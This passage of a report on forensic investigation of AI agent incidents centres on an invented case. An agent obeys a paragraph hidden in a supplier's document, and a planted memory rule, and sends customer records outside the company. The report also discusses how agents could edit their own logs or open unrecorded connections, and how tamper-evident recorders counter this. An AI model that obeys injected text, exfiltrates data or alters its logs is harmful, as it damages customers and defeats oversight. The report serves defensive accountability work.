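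Replay can mislead when several agents could have caused the same harm. Suppose the company had two agents working through the same folder. Agent A sent the records, and agent B saw that the request was complete and did nothing. If the examiner removes A and reruns the episode, B sends the records instead. If the examiner removes B, A still sends them. The records are sent in both replays, so neither agent seems to have mattered.

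Sardianos and colleagues use the term "attribution laundering" for deliberately spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that none of them is necessary. One remedy is to hold some agents to what they actually did while testing the removal of another. If the examiner keeps B inactive, as it was on Tuesday, removing A prevents the loss, which identifies A as a cause. The report should state how many agents the examiner had to hold to their actual behavior, which here is one. A search that finds no cause doesn't clear anyone, because it covers only combinations up to a chosen size.

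They also propose a number, the synergy residual, to show when a loss came from a combination of agents. It takes the harm averted by removing all the agents, subtracts the sum of the harm averted by removing each one alone, and divides the result by the harm averted by removing all of them. For a set of agents *A*, this is

*ρ* = (*v(A)* − Σ *v({a})*) / *v(A)*.

The table works through four invented arrangements in which removing every agent always prevents the loss.

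| Arrangement | Harm averted by removing all | Harm averted by removing each alone | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two agents can send the records | 1 | 0 and 0 | (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 |
| One agent must pack the records and another must send them | 1 | 1 and 1 | (1 − 2) / 1 = −1 |
| One agent packs and sends them, and another does nothing relevant | 1 | 1 and 0 | (1 − 1) / 1 = 0 |
| One agent must pack them, and either of two others can send them | 1 | 1, 0 and 0 | (1 − 1) / 1 = 0 |

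A residual of 1 means that neither agent was individually necessary, and a residual of −1 means that each was. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among participants, does not show this difference because it assigns each agent one half in both cases. Sardianos and colleagues recommend reporting the two measures together.

One weakness is that the last two rows have the same residual, although one loss came from a single agent and the other involved interchangeable ones. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the measure behaves when some agents are interchangeable and others are necessary. A high residual also doesn't prove intent, since many companies run duplicate agents for reliability. Nobody has tested the proposed measure in the field, and an examiner would have trouble defending it in court today.

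### Automated fault-finding

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of computation, so researchers have asked language models to read the log and identify the fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When, built from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems, most of them generated by an algorithm. The task is to identify the agent at fault and the step containing the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

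Three human experts labeled the correct answers by reading the logs rather than rerunning the systems. They spent about 84 hours on the work and were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

In 2025, the best average accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, compared with about 21% and 12% for random guessing. Models were best at naming the agent when they read the whole log at once, and best at naming the step when they read one step at a time.

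Accuracy has since risen a great deal. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn the log into a graph of which steps used the output of earlier ones. A second model then works backward from the failure, much as BackTracker does through processes and files, and checks each link against the log. The table compares this method with having a model read the whole log at once. The models were not given the correct answer to the original task in either case.

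| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-crafted system | Step, hand-crafted system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, GPT-4o (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Whole log, Opus 5 (2026) | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Influence graph, Opus 5 (2026) | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement in finding the step came from the newer model, and the graph added less. On the hand-crafted system, whose logs have up to 130 steps, even the best method picks the wrong step about 70% of the time. Bakish and colleagues also report that their method comes within three steps of the right answer in 84% of the generated systems' failures, but that is a wide margin for logs with at most ten steps.

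A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids relying on human judgment. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers created its 12,326 failed runs by taking successful runs and injecting one error that changed the outcome of each. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls performance on the benchmark's single-agent runs "nearly saturated".

High scores on Who&When Pro may not carry over to real incidents. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a simple classifier on its two text-based systems that record the agents' reasoning. The classifier read the reasoning in each step separately and found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. It could not compare each step with the rest of the run, so it must have recognized the wording of injected errors.

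Three general-purpose models scored 56% to 59% on one of these systems, but only 11% to 15% without the reasoning text. This supports using reasoning as a lead, although the injected errors may have made the reasoning unusually revealing. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. The trained models had learned to rely on the reasoning stopping at the faulty step, as it almost always did in the original runs.

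Many agent failures have no decisive step to find. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of customer service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible. In the benchmark data they examined, a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, but its accuracy fell to near chance on failures with a confirmed decisive step.

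A stolen archive is more like the 66 confirmed cases, because an agent has to take an action to send it. An investigator should therefore check how well a tool performs on harmful actions and how much it improves on blaming the last step.

Counting causes across many incidents can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at which route successful attacks took in a test set for agent safety. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of them, but 84.6% of the test tasks the researchers could classify used that route, so the figure mostly reflected how the test set was built, not how dangerous the route was.

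For now, these tools are best at suggesting where to look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the automated proposal separately from the conclusion that a human reviewer signs, and ruling out faults in the test environment before blaming the agent. *CARE* (2026), which covers customer service agents in commercial use, describes replays that vary the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If the replays don't isolate the cause, the record keeps the label "unknown". The invented company could use such replays to find out whether a different model would have refused the supplier's request.

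### Who is answerable

In the invented case, an outsider wrote the paragraph, an employee wrote the line about suppliers, and in August someone approved the agent's permission to send files. A convincing replay might show that the loss depended on all three actions, but it would not show who is responsible or how to divide the blame.

Sardianos and colleagues would trace each action to the person or organization the agent was acting for, then consider what that party could have foreseen and controlled. Before naming anyone, they would require replay evidence and matching records from independent sources in separate organizations. They cite a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments, so their design supplies evidence and measurements but does not decide who is responsible.

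An examiner can take the same position and report the facts that bear on responsibility, such as whether the employee knew that the agent could send files outside the company, whether anyone had warned the manager who approved that permission, and whether somebody could have stopped the transfer during the 11 minutes it took. Managers, regulators or a court can then decide how much each fact matters.

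Customers who sue over the loss may find the cause hard to prove. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants by creating a rebuttable presumption of causation. Without that presumption, a customer may need replay evidence, and only the company and its model provider have the records to produce it.

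## Recording agent activity before an incident

An examiner can replay the hypothetical agent's activity that evening only if someone saved its instructions, memory and tool responses at the time. Forensic readiness means arranging before an incident for the evidence an investigation will need. Tan (2001), in *Forensic Readiness*, said it should make incident data as useful as possible and keep the cost of forensics low. In 2004 Robert Rowlingson turned the idea into a ten-step process for organizations.

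Tan took his evidence on cost from a contest in which 13 people examined disk images of a compromised computer. The intruders had spent about two hours on the machine, while the forensic work averaged 40 billable hours, not counting the time to copy the disk and restore the system. Tan thought that one good lead, such as the time of an intrusion alarm, could halve an 80-hour investigation.

### What readiness costs

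Tan warned that "what is not logged is lost," but he also thought logging everything would produce an unmanageable mess. For a single agent, storage is probably the smallest obstacle to logging everything. Suppose the invented agent sends its model 500 requests an evening, each with 400 KB of text. Saving them all in full would take 200 MB an evening, or 73 GB a year, which fits on a cheap drive. Much of the text repeats from one request to the next, so saving each document once and referring to it by its hash would take far less space.

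Privacy is a harder problem because a full log copies the data the company is trying to protect. If the agent opens a customer's contract, the record of the tool's result contains the contract, and a thief may find that copy easier to steal than the original. The log also holds whatever the salespeople typed, including remarks they never expected anyone to keep.

The log can also hurt the company in court, because opposing lawyers can request it. Tan accepted that the right retention period might be anywhere from zero to seven years, depending on the law, the company's agreements and its tolerance for that risk. A company can usually choose a short period in advance, but it can't safely keep deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit.

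### What an investigator of an agent needs

| Record | Question it could answer in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Model version, sampling settings and seed | Can the examiner replay Tuesday night with the same model? |
| Complete context of each request | Did the model receive the employee's line about suppliers along with the supplier's paragraph? |
| Tool calls, with full inputs and results | Which document contained the address that received the archive? |
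| Memory writes, with the author and the earlier text | Who added "always grant suppliers' requests", and when? |
| Delegations | Did the main agent decide to pack the records, or did a subagent? |
| Approvals | Did anyone approve the transfer, and what did the screen show them? |
| Credential for each step | Which account opened the customer files, and on whose behalf? |

The context matters most for establishing the cause, and OpenClaw doesn't keep a complete copy of it. Approvals are also easy to record badly. An entry showing that a manager clicked "approve" at 23:57 proves little if the manager was asked only whether to send a file to a partner and wasn't shown the address or the file's contents.

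### Recorders the agent cannot reach

An agent that can edit files might alter any log on its own server. HANSARD, the design that Sardianos and colleagues propose, therefore puts the recorders outside the agents' reach, at five points:

- requests to a model
- tool calls
- messages between agents
- writes to memory
- delegation of tasks

The recorders, called witnesses, are not agents, so a hidden instruction in a document can't steer them. Each signs its entries with a key stored in a protected part of the hardware.

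Witnesses also label each piece of the model's context with its source, and the agent can't change the label. In the invented case, the supplier's paragraph would be labelled as coming from an outside document, so the examiner wouldn't have to work out its source later. The agent might still have obeyed the paragraph, since Sardianos and colleagues cite evidence that text marked as untrusted still influences models. But the label could trigger an alarm if the agent copied the paragraph into its memory without a recorded check. The system could then quarantine that memory entry, or hold an action until a person approved it.

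Before the agents start work, the company seals and publishes a readiness profile. It lists the channels the witnesses record, the known channels they don't, the alarm thresholds, the retention periods and the arrangements for replay. A court could then tell whether the company had lost a record or had never planned to keep it. If the invented company's profile had listed memory writes as recorded, the company would have to explain an empty memory log.

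### A hash chain with a missing entry

Each witness numbers its entries and links them in a hash chain, in which every hash depends on the one before. For entry *n* with content *r(n)*, the hash is

*h(n)* = *H*(*n*, *r(n)*, *h(n − 1)*),

where *H* is a hash function. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that each record's content converts to a number, and that *H* takes the last two digits of *n* + *r(n)* + 3 × *h(n − 1)*. The hash of entry 40 is 20. The invented agent's chain of tool calls might then continue like this:

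| No. | Tool call | *r(n)* | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Read the supplier's document | 25 | 41 + 25 + 3 × 20 = 126 | 26 |
| 42 | Run the archive program | 58 | 42 + 58 + 3 × 26 = 178 | 78 |
| 43 | Send the archive | 33 | 43 + 33 + 3 × 78 = 310 | 10 |
| 44 | Save the evening summary | 61 | 44 + 61 + 3 × 10 = 135 | 35 |

Suppose someone alters entry 42 to read "list a folder", which converts to 19. The calculation now gives 42 + 19 + 78 = 139, so the hash should be 39, but the log still contains 78. If the forger changes the stored hash to 39, entry 43 no longer matches, because its hash should now be 93 instead of 10. To hide the change, the forger must recalculate every later hash, which changes the last one from 35 to 84.

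If the forger instead deletes entry 43, the numbers run 41, 42, 44, and an examiner can see that an entry is missing. The hashes also no longer match, since calculating entry 44's hash from entry 42 gives 39, while the log still contains 35. Renumbering entry 44 as 43 would close the gap, but then the last hash would have to be 38, not 35.

Either forgery could still succeed if the forger can rewrite the whole chain and nobody else has a copy of the last hash. HANSARD's witnesses therefore continuously publish hashes to an outside log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Without the published hashes, someone could also delete entries 43 and 44 from the end of the chain and leave a shorter one with no visible fault. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, because a forger could easily find another record with the same two-digit hash.

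The missing number shows only that entry 43 existed. To find out what it contained, the examiner would have to check other sources, starting with the firewall log.

A chain can't reveal activity that no witness recorded. If the agent ran a script that opened its own connection to the outside computer, the witness might record the start of the script but not the transfer, and the numbers would show no gap. A dishonest recorder could also ignore an action before numbering it, or record a false one. Sardianos and colleagues concede that no design can prevent this within one organization's systems. At best, records from another organization will contradict the false log.

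For that reason, they want model providers, tool providers and the companies that use agents to publish hashes of their own logs and disclose the contents only under legal process. Hashes take up little space, so an organization can keep them for years after deleting the text. If the invented company's model provider later produced a copy of Tuesday's requests, the examiner could check it against the old hashes.

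### Limits on what a report may claim

HANSARD also ties the strength of a finding to four tiers of evidence.

| Tier | Basis | Strongest claim it allows |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from the available records | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record with proof against alteration and omission on the recorded channels | What the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays with a stated margin of error | What caused the harm |
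| E3 | E2, plus matching records from independent organizations | Which person or organization the agent was acting for |

Preparations made before the incident determine the highest tier a finding can reach. In Sardianos and colleagues' view, no later work can raise that limit. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0. Recording the listed channels and saving what a replay needs makes E1 and E2 possible, and E3 also requires standing agreements with other organizations.

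This rule is sensible for claims about cause or responsibility, where it is easy to write a fluent account that goes beyond the evidence, but it seems too strict for simpler findings. The invented company had no sealed recording, so under the design its whole account would be a hypothesis and "not evidence". Yet the agent's transcript, the file server's audit log and the firewall log come from three different machines and are consistent. They could rate C4 on Casey's scale, and an American court would readily find them relevant.

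Nobody has built or tested HANSARD as a whole. Recording at five points would slow the agents down, and Sardianos and colleagues don't know whether a busy company could tolerate the delay. The alarms may also go off too often, because companies run duplicate agents for reliability, and the duplicates can look like an attempt to spread the blame.

A company could adopt part of the design more cheaply by sending the agent's model requests and tool calls through a gateway on another machine, where the agent has no account. The gateway would save them in a hash chain, and the company could email the latest hash to its outside lawyers every night. This would protect far less against a dishonest recorder than HANSARD does, but the hypothetical examiner would have had the agent's full context for Tuesday.

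### What monitoring software records

Most companies will probably record whatever their existing monitoring software supports. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for the data that programs report about their own operation. In OpenTelemetry, a span is the record of a single operation, such as one tool call.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model, and sampling settings such as the seed. An investigator planning a replay would want all of these. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers individual model and tool calls. It recommends recording a tool's name and the call's identifier, but developers have to turn on recording of the tool's inputs and results, and of the model's instructions, the messages it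 receives and its output. OpenTelemetry's reasons for leaving this content out by default include storage costs, regulation and the need to restrict who can read sensitive text.

With these defaults, the record for 23:58 might show that the invented agent called a tool named "send_file" and how long the call took. It would not show the file or the address, and the record of the model's request would omit the supplier's paragraph.

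For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message text separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. This also suits forensic work, because a company can let engineers see the timings while only investigators can open the text. The examiner still has to check how the company set up the storage, because the conventions allow software to shorten or filter messages and to modify them before storage. The saved text may therefore not be exactly what the model received.

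Sampling can also discard evidence. Monitoring systems often keep only some of their spans to save money, and one that kept 1% would probably lose the record of the transfer. OpenTelemetry recommends that software with a function for uploading the text run it whether or not the system keeps the span. A company with forensic needs would benefit from keeping every span for actions that change or send data.

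Some of the records an investigator needs have no obvious place in the conventions. The April 2026 version lists standard operations such as running a tool and invoking an agent, but none for a memory write or a person's approval. Its agent and tool spans also have no field for the credential. Developers can add their own fields, but companies may name them differently.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21. Older software may keep using earlier field names by default, so two agents in the same company could record the same action under different names. An examiner should find out which version each agent used before concluding that a field is empty.

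### Whose authority the agent was using

The hypothetical file server can't distinguish between 30 salespeople who share one service account, even with better monitoring. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, proposes a project to test how existing standards can be used to identify agents, limit what they may do, and link their actions to the people who authorized them.

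One candidate standard is OAuth, which the Drift connections also used. For each task, the agent in the invented company could receive a short-lived token naming both the agent and the salesperson. The file server could then log both names when the agent opened a customer file. An attacker would also gain less from stealing one token than from stealing the password of a permanent service account.

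The token would not have identified the outsider. The agent processed new documents on a schedule, so its token would presumably have named the employee who set it up, while the request came from the supplier's paragraph. To trace the request to its source, the company would also have to track where the agent's inputs came from, which the NIST paper lists as a separate area of interest.

Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Hash chains and outside recorders partly achieve this for actions. They help much less with intent, because the reason an agent logs may be false even if no one has altered the record.

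NIST's work is still at an early stage. It took comments on the concept paper until April 2, 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as still planned. NIST also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series, in October. The first project would cover agents inside an organization and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it may not help a company whose systems a stranger's agent has entered.

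### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some logging compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. Four of its articles matter most to an investigator:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
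| 19 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system, must do the same with the logs under its control, and must inform the provider of a serious incident immediately |
| 73 | The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it |

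Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the retention period. The reporting deadline drops to ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. To protect the evidence, Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause.

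A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties may never apply to the invented agent, since sorting documents and sending files to business partners are not among the listed purposes. A similar agent used to rank job applicants would probably be high-risk.

Even if the Act did apply, the examiner might be unable to answer the main questions from a compliant log. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets specific minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. For the invented agent, a log of every tool call and its outcome might well comply. It would show that the agent packed and sent the records, but perhaps not what text the model had received. Without that text, the examiner couldn't test whether the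 employee's line about suppliers had changed what the agent did, although Article 73 requires the provider to report once it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one.

The article doesn't mention hash chains or outside recorders, so a log that the agent could edit might also comply. Neither the hypothetical company nor its provider has to keep logs outside its control. If the model runs on a third company's machines, the most useful record may be on those machines, and the hypothetical company would need a contract that gives it access.

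Six months may also be too short. Sardianos and colleagues point out that intruders can stay undetected for a long time and that lawsuits take even longer. If the employee had added the line to the agent's memory eight months before the theft, the Act's retention rule would already have allowed the company to delete the entry showing who wrote it.
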